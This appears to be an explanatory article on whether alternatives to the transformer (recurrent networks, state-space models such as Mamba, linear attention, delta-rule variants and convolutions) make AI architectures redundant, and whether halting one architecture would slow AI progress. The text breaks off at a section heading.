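# Architectural redundancy in AI and whether halting one approach slows progress

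## What an architecture is, and what it means to call one redundant

Architectural redundancy in artificial intelligence (AI) means that a second neural network design can do the same job as the first at a similar cost. The idea matters mostly because of the transformer, a design that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Most of today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use it either alone or combined with other designs. Several rival designs lost ground to the transformer but later came close to its results after fairly limited changes. Some people infer from this that stopping work on a single design would slow AI very little. Others infer that safety research fitted to the transformer may stop being useful if developers switch to another design.

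Both inferences depend on what counts as "the same job" and "a similar cost". A design can match the transformer in a small model but fall behind in a large one, or match it on ordinary prose but fail to copy a phone number. A claim of redundancy therefore needs a stated scale, date and task.

### Next-token prediction, loss and compute

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The adjustable numbers in those steps are its parameters, and training sets their values. The steps are grouped into layers, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its input. The architecture, which is fixed before training, specifies which operations the network applies and in what order.

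A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the text. During pretraining, the first main stage of training, it predicts the next token at every position in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more probable. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence this process produces.

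Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives 0.11. The average over many tokens is the model's loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Developers still use it to track progress. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's own figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since.

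Training compute is the total arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on decimal numbers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb that training a transformer takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts the largest training run it knows of at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly four million times as much. It estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

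### Mixing across positions

Inside a language model, two kinds of layer do different work. A sequence mixer moves information between positions. A position-wise layer processes the vector at each position alone, with the same parameters everywhere. The mixer is where the rival designs differ most, and one unfinished sentence is enough to show how:

"The plates that Ana left on the kitchen table"

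The next word should be "were" and not "was". The reason is the word "plates", seven positions before "table".

Attention is the transformer's mixer. At "table" the network computes a vector called a query and compares it with another vector, a key, at each of the nine positions. Each comparison produces a score, and a function called softmax turns the nine scores into positive weights that add up to one. The output is a weighted sum of a third set of vectors, the values. If training has gone well, "plates" gets a large weight and the information that the subject is plural reaches "table" in one step, however far apart the two words are. But every position needs a comparison with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons.

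A recurrent network reads the sentence from left to right and keeps a fixed-size memory called its state. At each word, it computes a new state from the old state and the new word. The plural has to enter the state at "plates" and remain there through seven more updates. The state is the same size after nine thousand words as after nine, so the computation per word stays constant, but everything worth keeping has to fit into that space.

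A convolution slides a filter of fixed width along the text. With a width of three, the output at "table" draws only on "the kitchen table". Each added layer widens the view by two words, so the information from "plates" arrives at the fourth layer. Filters that skip positions need fewer layers, in this case two.

The position-wise layer comes after any of these mixers. It takes the vector at "table", which now also carries the plural, and moves it towards a prediction of "were". *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes both attention and state-space models (recurrent networks with a linear update rule) with the same formula, Y = M(X)X. Y is the output, X holds the vectors for all positions, and M is a grid of numbers that sets how much each position takes from each of the others. The two designs differ in how they fill in M and in whether they ever write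 it out in full.

### Why recurrent networks lost ground after 2017

Attention is older than the transformer. As *Attention, Dynamic Wave and Hybrid Sequence Mixers in Language Models* (2026) notes, it began as an addition to recurrent translation models. What Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did was to remove the recurrence and keep the attention. Their comparison of the three mixers uses n for the number of positions, d for the length of each vector and k for the width of the filter:

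| Mixer | Arithmetic per layer grows with | Steps that must run one after another | Longest path between two positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | n² · d | constant | constant |
| Recurrence | n · d² | n | n |
| Convolution | k · n · d² | constant | logₖ n, with filters that skip positions |

The difference in the middle column did the most to decide the outcome. A recurrent network must compute its state at the eighth word before its state at the ninth, and training must calculate the corrections one word at a time in reverse order. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the work cannot be spread over more processors as the text gets longer. Attention does not require this word-by-word order, and the whole text is available during training, so graphics chips, which do many calculations at once,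 can process all positions together.

Attention's quadratic scaling was not a burden at the time either. By the formulas in the table, attention needs about one-seventeenth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a sentence of 30 tokens and vectors of length 512. For a text of 100,000 tokens, it needs nearly 200 times as much, which is one reason interest in recurrence came back.

On English-to-German translation, the larger transformer scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, after about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training. The best earlier system, a combination of several convolutional models, had scored 26.36 with more than three times the compute. *State-space modeling in long sequence processing*, a survey of recurrent models, attributes the decline of recurrence after 2017 mainly to how easily transformer training runs in parallel.

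Transformers had an advantage besides speed. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the standard recurrent networks of the time, on the same text. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but fell behind on later ones, where there was more to remember.

### Three levels at which a halt or a replacement can apply

People who say that "the transformer" could be stopped or replaced may mean any of three things by it. The narrowest is the sequence mixer, in which case something else replaces attention and the rest of the network stays the same. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) makes this kind of comparison between a transformer and xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, and names the mixer as the crucial difference.

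Next comes the whole architecture, which includes everything around the mixer. That surrounding part is easy to overlook. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), a mixer on its own is unstable in training, and it needs what the text calls a scaffold:

B[f] = (id + g∘Norm) ∘ (id + f∘Norm)

The formula is read from right to left. The block rescales its input (Norm), passes it through the mixer f, and adds the output to the original input (id). It then does the same to the result with a second operation g, which acts on each position separately. Large models stack dozens of these blocks. Attention, recurrence and convolution can all serve as f.

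The widest level is the paradigm, which includes the training method and the data as well as the architecture. One example is next-token prediction on internet text, followed by reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers can train either a recurrent network or a transformer this way.

Showing that one component is redundant does not show that the architecture around it is. *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision* (2021) replaced attention in an image model with pooling, which averages neighbouring positions and has no parameters. The model remained competitive, so attention was redundant for those vision tasks at that scale. But the paper kept the rest of the transformer's design, and argued that this design mattered more than the method used to mix information between positions.

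If a recurrent network matched the transformer at next-token prediction, the transformer would be redundant for that job. But a halt on next-token pretraining would stop both networks, so the substitute that mattered would be another way to train. One candidate is masked diffusion, in which the network fills in tokens hidden at random places in the text. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, trained the same style of transformer both ways. Diffusion needed 12.8 times the compute to reach the same loss, measured at 10²⁰ FLOP. An older way of scoring the same models gave 17.8, so part of the apparent gap came from the measurement. The variant that needed the least compute reduced the figure to 3.0 by rearranging the transformer and processing the text in blocks of four tokens, which makes it more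 like next-token prediction, the method it would have to replace.

### Four tests of redundancy

**Equal loss at equal compute.** Researchers fix a budget in FLOP, train models of several sizes on as much text as the budget allows, and take the lowest loss. They then work out how much compute the other design needs to reach that loss. The result can depend on how they count compute. The six-FLOP rule leaves out the arithmetic of comparing positions, which takes a larger share of the compute in some designs than in others, so Wang and colleagues counted it in full. The result can also depend on text length. In the xLSTM study, longer inputs reduced the number of tokens that the transformer could train on within a fixed budget but did not change the number for xLSTM.

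**Equal improvement with scale.** Loss falls with compute roughly along a curve of the form L = a · C^(−α), where C is compute and a and α are constants fitted to the measurements. Kaplan and colleagues put α at about 0.050 for transformers. This curve is so flat that a rival whose loss is 5% higher at every scale needs 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7 times, the compute to catch up. That multiple stays constant if both designs have the same α, but it grows with scale if the rival's α is smaller, in which case tests on small models will understate the gap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as transformers to reach an easy loss target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

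**Equal abilities on tasks.** Two models can have nearly the same loss but differ sharply on tasks that require reproducing an exact item from far back, because loss is an average over all tokens and few of them require this. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* points to exact retrieval as a likely source of differences, since a state that compresses the past can limit it.

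**Availability when needed.** Before a company can train a published design on short notice, someone has to have written fast code for it, found settings that keep training stable, and tried it at a large size. Developers have already trained a model with hundreds of billions of parameters in which seven of every eight mixing layers use linear attention, a variant of attention that needs less computation and can run as a recurrence, and the eighth uses ordinary attention. That model shows that linear attention can run at scale, but it would not be a substitute if the halt covered attention itself.

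### The argument about halting one approach

A targeted halt is a rule or agreement that stops work on one architecture, training method or kind of training run while other AI work continues. Halting whole categories of work is among the meanings of "slowing down" in AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI*. The case against expecting much from a halt on a single architecture has four premises:

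1. Substitutes exist. Some other design can already do what the halted one does. A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, named RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, all of them recurrent, as designs that had reached parity with the transformer.
2. They cost little more at the largest scale. In 2022 *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* offered this as a bet: a recurrent network had apparently matched transformers of similar size, and the essay invited readers to say how much they would stake against its keeping pace in far larger models.
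3. Developers would find and adopt them soon. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes the point about whole paradigms. If scaling stalled, there would be a few months of confusion while the leading companies tried out proposals that they "already have lying around".
4. The halt does not cover them. A rule against attention leaves recurrent networks alone, whereas a cap on training compute applies to every design.

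According to the 2022 essay, halting one approach delays progress only slightly: "One research path may die, but another five take its place."

A parallel argument concerns safety work. If developers can change architecture or paradigm fairly easily, methods that rely on one design's internals may stop working after a switch. On this view, research on how to inspect or control transformers could be useful only briefly, and work that makes fewer assumptions about the design would be the safer choice.

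## How recurrent networks and state-space models were improved

The transformer usually displaced an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed in 1997. Later designs kept the running state but changed the update rule. Researchers made the update linear, let each new token set how quickly the state decays, enlarged the state from a vector to a matrix, and found an efficient way to overwrite old entries in it.

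### The LSTM and its two handicaps

An LSTM carries two vectors from one position to the next. The cell state c is the long-term store, and the hidden state h is what the layer passes on. At position t, the layer combines the new input xₜ with the previous hidden state hₜ₋₁:

| Part | Formula | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | fₜ = σ(W₁[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | How much of each old entry to keep |
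| Input gate | iₜ = σ(W₂[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | How much new content to add |
| Output gate | oₜ = σ(W₃[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | How much of the cell state to pass on |
| New content | c̃ₜ = tanh(W₄[xₜ, hₜ₋₁]) | What to add |
| Cell state | cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ c̃ₜ | The updated store |
| Hidden state | hₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ) | The output |

Each W is a matrix of learned parameters. σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into −1 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In "The plates that Ana left on the kitchen table", one entry of c might record that the subject is plural. Over the next seven words, forget gates close to 1 would preserve that entry, and input gates close to 0 would keep those words from changing it.

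The first handicap is slow training. Every gate needs hₜ₋₁, so the network has to process words one at a time, which the transformer avoided. This leaves most of a graphics chip's arithmetic units idle. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* (2026) describes a related problem in which training corrections have to travel back through every step between a word and its later use, and can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control on the way. The LSTM's gates reduce the shrinking, but the network still has to process words in order.

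The other handicap is the small state. A layer with a width of 4,096 stores only 4,096 numbers in its cell state, and enlarging the state adds many parameters. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (Feng, Tung and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of parameters in an LSTM layer at about 4d(m + d), where d is the size of the state and m the size of the input. When the state is much larger than the input, doubling d nearly quadruples the parameters.

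### A linear update that can run in parallel

To repair the first handicap, researchers removed hₜ₋₁ from the gates and tanh from the path between one state and the next. Each entry of the state then follows a simple rule:

hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ

Here aₜ and bₜ depend at most on the input, so the computer can calculate all of them at once. It can also compute the states in parallel, because two steps combine into a single step of the same kind. Applying (a₁, b₁) and then (a₂, b₂) multiplies the old state by a₂a₁ and adds a₂b₁ + b₂. A parallel scan uses this fact to combine many steps at the same time.

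Suppose that the state starts at zero, every a is 0.5, and b takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4. Going one by one takes four steps:

- h₁ = 0.5 × 0 + 1 = 1
- h₂ = 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5
- h₃ = 0.5 × 2.5 + 3 = 4.25
- h₄ = 0.5 × 4.25 + 4 = 6.125

The scan handles the two halves simultaneously and then joins them:

- Steps 1 and 2 together multiply the state by 0.25 and add 0.5 × 1 + 2 = 2.5.
- Steps 3 and 4 together multiply the state by 0.25 and add 0.5 × 3 + 4 = 5.5.
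- All four together multiply it by 0.0625 and add 0.25 × 2.5 + 5.5 = 6.125.

This gives the same final state in two rounds instead of four. A text of 4,096 tokens needs 12 rounds, plus a second sweep of about the same length to compute the intermediate states. The trick fails if the result of each step passes through a tanh, because nested tanhs do not reduce to one multiplication and one addition.

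In *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length*, Martin and Cundy (2017) applied the scan to recurrent networks. They wrote a kernel (a program that runs directly on the graphics chip) that made several existing recurrent designs up to nine times faster. They also trained a linear substitute for the LSTM on an artificial task that required information from a million steps earlier. A remedy for slow training was therefore available the year the transformer appeared, but it was years before a network built this way did well on language.

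S4, which Gu and colleagues introduced in 2021, helped revive interest in these models. It is a state-space model, a type of model from control theory. S4 treats the input as samples of a continuous signal and makes the state follow a linear differential equation. In discrete steps, the equation becomes hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ. Because A and B are the same at every position, S4 can also compute its output during training as one long convolution. S4 did well on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with inputs of roughly 1,000 to 16,000 positions. Transformers did poorly on most of these tasks.

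S4 came with a lot of theory about how to set A at the start of training. In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested how much of it was necessary. They put an ordinary recurrent layer into a six-layer network like S4's and changed one thing at a time. The figures below show percentage accuracy on three Long Range Arena tasks: classifying small photographs fed in pixel by pixel, evaluating nested lists of operations, and judging whether a path connects two points in an image.

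| Recurrent layer | Photographs | Lists | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with tanh | 69.9 | 43.9 | chance |
| tanh removed | 72.2 | 50.4 | chance |
| Separate complex multiplier for each entry | 86.5 | 58.8 | chance |
| Multipliers stored as size and angle | 85.4 | 60.5 | 65.4 |
| Sizes kept below 1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 93.5 |
| Tuned starting sizes | 88.1 | 59.4 | 94.4 |
| Inputs rescaled (the Linear Recurrent Unit) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 95.1 |
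| S4, as originally published | 91.1 | 59.6 | 94.2 |

Giving each entry its own multiplier stops entries from mixing inside the recurrence, and it made training about eight times faster on the photographs. The size of each multiplier matters because the network applies it so many times. After 1,000 steps, a multiplier of 0.9 reduces an entry to about 10⁻⁴⁶ of its original value, 0.999 leaves 37% of it, and 1.01 increases it more than 20,000-fold. To retain information over many steps, the network needs multipliers just below 1, but training easily pushes them above 1.

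The Linear Recurrent Unit has the update hₜ = λ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + γ ⊙ (Bxₜ), where λ holds the multipliers and γ rescales the input. It came close to S4 on the Long Range Arena without the continuous-time theory, which is good evidence that an old design had mainly needed better engineering. This evidence does not extend to writing text, because the benchmark does not test next-token prediction.

### Letting the input control forgetting

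S4 and the Linear Recurrent Unit use the same multipliers at every position, so the state decays equally fast after "plates" and after "that", although only "plates" is worth remembering. An LSTM's forget gate responds to the input, an ability that the linear designs lost.

Mamba, which Gu and Dao published in 2023, restored it. The layer calculates a step size Δₜ from the current token and updates the state as follows:

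hₜ = exp(ΔₜA)hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

A is negative, so a larger step size Δₜ erases more of the old state and gives the new token more weight. With A = −1, the model keeps 99% of the old state when Δₜ is 0.01 and 5% when Δₜ is 3. Bₜ and the vector that reads the result out of the state also depend on the token. Mamba uses a scan because the long convolution doesn't work when the multipliers vary.

The change improved accuracy on selective copying, a task in which a network receives 16 meaningful tokens scattered among thousands of meaningless ones and has to reproduce the 16. In figures that Feng and colleagues took from the Mamba paper, accuracy rose from 18.3% with S4 layers to 97.0% when the same network used Mamba's layers.

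Feng and colleagues then asked whether the older gated networks would have been good enough after the same repair. They started with the LSTM and the GRU, a simpler relative from 2014 with fewer gates. They removed the previous state from the gates, dropped tanh, and cut whatever this left without a purpose. The reduced GRU, minGRU, has three lines:

- zₜ = σ(W₁xₜ)
- h̃ₜ = W₂xₜ
- hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ

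The last line has the form a scan can handle, with a = 1 − z and b = z ⊙ h̃. The reduced LSTM, minLSTM, keeps separate forget and input gates: hₜ = fₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ h̃ₜ. The two gates can be rescaled to sum to 1.

At a sequence length of 4,096, a training step was 1,324 times faster for minGRU than for the GRU and 1,361 times faster for minLSTM than for the LSTM. The comparison used plain PyTorch code for all four networks rather than PyTorch's optimised GRU and LSTM, so the practical advantage would be smaller. minGRU and minLSTM also needed about 88% more memory in training.

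With one layer, minGRU scored only 37.0% on selective copying, because removing the previous state from its gates left them dependent on the current token alone. With three layers, it scored 99.5%. Higher layers receive inputs that already contain information about earlier tokens, so adding layers partly makes up for the missing connection.

In a very small language test, Feng and colleagues trained three-layer networks on about one million characters of Shakespeare. The losses on unseen text were 1.548 for minGRU, 1.555 for minLSTM, 1.575 for Mamba and 1.547 for a transformer. The transformer took 2,000 training steps to reach its best result and minGRU took 575. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their older graphics chips, with 16 GB of memory, ruled out larger experiments. They expect the results to hold at scale because the minimal networks resemble modern recurrent designs, but a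 test on a million characters is too small to confirm that. The history of the design is more informative than the losses. Feng and colleagues point out that minGRU is the linear layer from Martin and Cundy's 2017 paper with one function removed.

### A matrix in place of a vector

The repairs so far made training faster but left the state small. Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes it much larger. As in ordinary attention, each token produces a query q, a key k and a value v. The layer stores each pair of key and value in a matrix S:

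Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The term vₜkₜᵀ multiplies every entry of the value by every entry of the key, so two vectors with 128 entries each produce a grid of 16,384 numbers. The layer reads from memory by computing Sₜqₜ. If the query equals one of the stored keys, and that key has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others, the result is exactly the value stored with that key.

One layer of this general type in *Super Apriel* (2026) has 32 such matrices, each 128 by 128, for a total of 524,288 numbers, 128 times as many as in a vector of length 4,096. By Feng and colleagues' formula, a single LSTM layer with a state that big would need more than a trillion parameters.

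The plain version of linear attention was much worse than a transformer at predicting text. It never removes anything, and the old pairs pile up until they interfere with one another. Adding input-dependent forgetting helped a lot. Mamba-2, from 2024, multiplies the whole matrix by a number between 0 and 1 that the current token determines:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

xLSTM arrived at nearly the same formula from the LSTM. In its parallel version the cell state is a matrix, and the forget and input gates are single numbers that depend only on the input: Cₜ = fₜCₜ₋₁ + iₜvₜkₜᵀ. It also allows exponential gates, which can exceed 1, and keeps a running total that stops the output from growing with them. A second type of xLSTM layer retains the old dependence on the previous hidden state and must therefore run step by step. According to Feng and colleagues, networks without that layer did about as well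 as networks with it, and sometimes better. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) scaled the design to seven billion parameters and reports results comparable to those of other models of that size, with faster text generation than Llama- and Mamba-based models.

### Overwriting with the delta rule

Multiplying the whole matrix by αₜ weakens every entry by the same factor. Suppose that in a text, Ana has 5 plates and Ben has 3, and later Ana has 9. If the key for Ana is (1, 0) and the key for Ben is (0, 1), the memory holds (5, 3) before the update. Plain linear attention adds the new number to the old one and gets (14, 3). With a decay of 0.5, the result is (11.5, 1.5), which is still wrong for Ana and is now wrong for Ben too.

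The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff devised in 1960 for training simple networks, first reads what the memory holds under the key and then replaces it:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ − βₜ(Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ + βₜvₜkₜᵀ = Sₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and βₜ is a writing strength between 0 and 1. The memory becomes (9, 3) with β = 1 and (7, 3) with β = 0.5, which puts Ana's value halfway between the old and new ones. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber built this rule into linear attention in 2021, in a design known as DeltaNet.

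DeltaNet has the opposite weakness to Mamba-2. It can correct one entry precisely, but it has no quick way to clear the memory when the subject changes. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined the two rules:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

When αₜ is near 1, this is the delta rule, and when αₜ is near 0, it wipes the memory. To compare the update rules, Yang and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Accuracy is averaged over eight tests of language and common sense.

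| Model | Update | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | Fixed decay | 19.08 | 52.0% |
| Mamba-2 | Input-dependent decay | 16.56 | 54.9% |
| DeltaNet | Delta rule without decay | 17.71 | 52.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Delta rule with input-dependent decay | 16.42 | 55.3% |

The models also differ in smaller details, so the update rule may not fully explain the differences in their results. Still, input-dependent forgetting seems to account for most of the improvement on ordinary text, where adding the delta rule helps little. Adding it helps much more when the model has to retrieve a specific item. When the task was to retrieve a number hidden in 4,000 tokens of essays, Mamba-2 got 56.2% right, DeltaNet 18.6% and Gated DeltaNet 92.2%. On retrieval from real documents, though, the transformer in the same study still did better than all the purely recurrent models.

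Kimi Delta Attention, which Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, introduced, replaces the single decay αₜ with a vector that has a separate rate for each entry of the key:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁diag(αₜ)(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

The notation diag(αₜ) means a matrix with those rates along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Separate rates let one part of the memory hold a fact for a long time while another part changes quickly. If all the rates are equal, the formula reduces to Gated DeltaNet's, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes. The same paper observes that one number, βₜ, still controls the whole overwriting step. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) instead uses separate strengths for erasing and writing. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) also found finer control useful in models with 340 million parameters, where it got the best perplexity when two further gates had a separate setting for each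 entry of the key.

RWKV, a recurrent design, went through most of these changes in turn. Early versions stored a vector that decayed at fixed, learned rates. In the notation of the survey by Tiezzi and colleagues, the main update was sₜ = e^(−w) ⊙ sₜ₋₁ + e^(kₜ) ⊙ vₜ, where w sets the rates. Version 5 replaced the vector with a matrix, and version 6 made the decay depend on the input. Version 7 uses Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(diag(dₜ) − aₜbₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ, a more general form of the gated delta rule in which the vectors that control erasing can differ from the key that controls writing.

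### Mamba-3 and the return of complex numbers

Some progress came from simplification. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how each model in the Mamba line simplified the multipliers. S4 had a structured matrix of complex numbers, Mamba had a list of real numbers, and Mamba-2 had a single real number. The simpler versions were easier to compute and predicted text about as well, but they lost the ability to tell reliably whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, which even a one-layer LSTM can do.

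A rotating state can track whether a sequence has an odd or even number of 1s by turning 180 degrees at every 1 and staying still at every 0, so that its final direction gives the answer. This is difficult for a state that only shrinks. Mamba-3 brings rotation back by using complex numbers. To limit the extra computation, it applies the rotations to the vectors used to write to and read from the state, much as many transformers rotate their queries and keys to mark position.

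Mamba-3 also changes what the layer writes. Each update draws on the previous token's input as well as the current one:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

A third change concerns the speed of text generation. A Mamba layer does about 2.5 operations for every byte it moves to or from memory, but an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295, so the chip spends most of its time waiting for data. A variant of Mamba-3 uses this idle time to write several inputs to the state at once. At 1.5 billion parameters, the basic Mamba-3 model scored 0.6 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet on average, and the variant scored 1.8 points higher. The variant also matched Mamba-2's perplexity with a state half the size of Mamba-2's.

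### Why some state-space models are linear attention

Mamba-2's formula differs from linear attention's by one factor, αₜ. Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, proved that this is more than a resemblance. The earlier example shows the idea. Instead of updating the state four times, one can write the final state as a weighted sum of all the inputs:

h₄ = 0.125 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 6.125

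The weight on each input is the product of all the multipliers applied after it. Now take a state-space model whose multiplier at each position is a single number aₜ. It writes with hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ and reads with yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ. Expanding it in the same way gives:

yₜ = Σ (aₜ × … × aₛ₊₁)(Cₜ · Bₛ)xₛ, summed over every position s up to t

The dot product Cₜ · Bₛ compares a vector at the current position with a vector at an earlier one, as attention compares a query with a key. If we rename C as the queries, B as the keys and x as the values, the formula for the whole text becomes Y = (L ⊙ QKᵀ)V. L is a matrix that holds the products of the multipliers and has zeros for later positions. If every multiplier equals 1, the formula is plain linear attention.

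The recurrence and the grid therefore calculate the same function, but the recurrence takes time proportional to the length of the text, while the grid takes time proportional to the square of that length. Dao and Gu also proved, as a partial converse, that if masked attention of this kind can run as a recurrence with bounded memory, its grid L must have the structure of a state-space model.

The equivalence does not cover the transformer's usual softmax attention, which takes the exponential of each comparison between a query and a key. To write that exponential as a product of a transformed query and a transformed key, both vectors would need infinitely many entries, and so would the state.

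### Old designs improved, or transformers altered?

Orvieto and colleagues started with an ordinary recurrent network, and Feng and colleagues with the LSTM and the GRU, while linear attention came from removing softmax from the transformer. Both lines of work led to nearly the same formulas, so the history supports both descriptions and can't settle which is right.

In Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3, the mixer is recurrent, but most of what surrounds it comes from the transformer. Both follow the layout of Llama, Meta's family of transformers, and put their own mixer where attention would be. Raschka, who writes guides to language-model design, describes Gated DeltaNet in current practice as an efficient layer inside a larger transformer recipe. Even the mixer no longer has gates that respond to the previous state, which were a defining feature of the LSTM. Such a network is best described as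 a transformer with a recurrent mixer, so it counts as a substitute for attention but much less clearly for the whole architecture.

Some researchers have tried to keep the older, nonlinear kind of recurrence. *Pretraining Recurrent Networks without Recurrence* trains nonlinear networks in parallel by giving them a target memory at every step. A separate model first learns what the memory should contain at each position, and the recurrent network then learns only how to get from one memory to the next. The method beat standard step-by-step training on simple stories and small images. But the separate model is a transformer, so the method depends on transformers being available.

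### How modest the changes were

The changes to the formulas are small. The minimal GRU comes mostly from deleting terms, the delta rule adds one subtraction, and Kimi Delta Attention replaces one number with a vector. Much of the work went into making the new formulas run fast.

Graphics chips have special units for multiplying matrices, which the original Mamba did not use. Mamba-2 reduced its multipliers to a single number partly to make use of these units. Its algorithm divides the text into chunks, uses the attention-like grid inside each chunk, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. This made the core of the layer two to eight times faster than Mamba's and allowed a state at least eight times as large. Dao and Gu saw software as another major obstacle, because the tools for training across many chips were developed around transformers, so they redesigned parts of the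 block to suit those tools.

The delta rule was harder to speed up because each step multiplies the state by a different matrix, I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ. DeltaNet was designed in 2021 but attracted little interest until 2024, when Yang and other collaborators published a fast way to train it. Their method uses a result from the 1980s that the product of many such matrices equals I minus a sum of simple terms, one for each token. The computer can then store a few vectors per chunk instead of building every matrix in turn.

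Kimi Delta Attention needed its own chunk method, and the first one was apparently far from ideal. According to third-party notes on *Kimi K3*, a later model from the same developer, Moonshot AI, the method divides by the accumulated decay. If an entry halves at every token, the divisor's reciprocal reaches 65,536 after 16 tokens, and numbers this large overflow the low-precision formats that chips process fastest. Changing how the model expresses its decay rates raised hardware utilization about tenfold, according to the notes.

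The changes were mathematically modest but took substantial engineering. Much of that engineering is now public, and later designs can reuse it. Zhang and colleagues released their kernel, as did Lahoti and colleagues, and *Gated DeltaNet-2* kept the chunk structure of Kimi Delta Attention. A developer replacing attention with one of these mixers today would start with working code, which nobody had in 2017.

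## How convolutional and other attention-free networks were improved

Convolutional networks required less change than recurrent networks, which needed new update rules before they could compete with transformers. In image recognition, researchers closed much of the gap with transformers by retraining an old network with newer methods, and most of the rest by adjusting its layout. In text, networks without attention matched transformers on some tasks but stayed well behind on others.

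### Convolution and the vision transformer

A convolutional filter for images is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network places the grid over each spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, and adds the results. Suppose every row of the filter is (−1, 0, 1). Over an evenly bright area, where every pixel is 1, the sum is 0. Where the left and middle columns are dark (0) and the right column is bright (1), the sum is 3, so this filter responds to vertical edges. The network uses the same weights at every spot, so it doesn't have to learn to detect edges separately in each part of the image.

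Convolutional networks dominated image recognition for most of the 2010s. The usual test was ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. A network's score is the percentage of test photographs for which its top guess is right. The standard design was the ResNet, introduced in 2015.

The vision transformer (ViT), introduced in 2020, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches, treats each patch as a token, and runs an almost unmodified transformer on them. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) compared ViTs with convolutional ResNets after pretraining on 300 million labelled images. It found that ViTs needed only a quarter to a half of the compute to reach the same accuracy, and that they were still improving at the largest size tried. This result is the main reason convolution seemed obsolete.

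Plain ViTs had trouble with large images because doubling an image's height and width multiplies the comparisons between patches by 16. The Swin Transformer (2021) reduced the comparisons by limiting attention to small windows and lowering the resolution in stages, much as convolutional networks do. *Early Convolutions Help Transformers See Better* (2021) went further and put ordinary convolutions at the input of a ViT. In that paper, transformers beat convolutional networks only when they had both these convolutions and large-scale pretraining.

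### From ResNet to ConvNeXt

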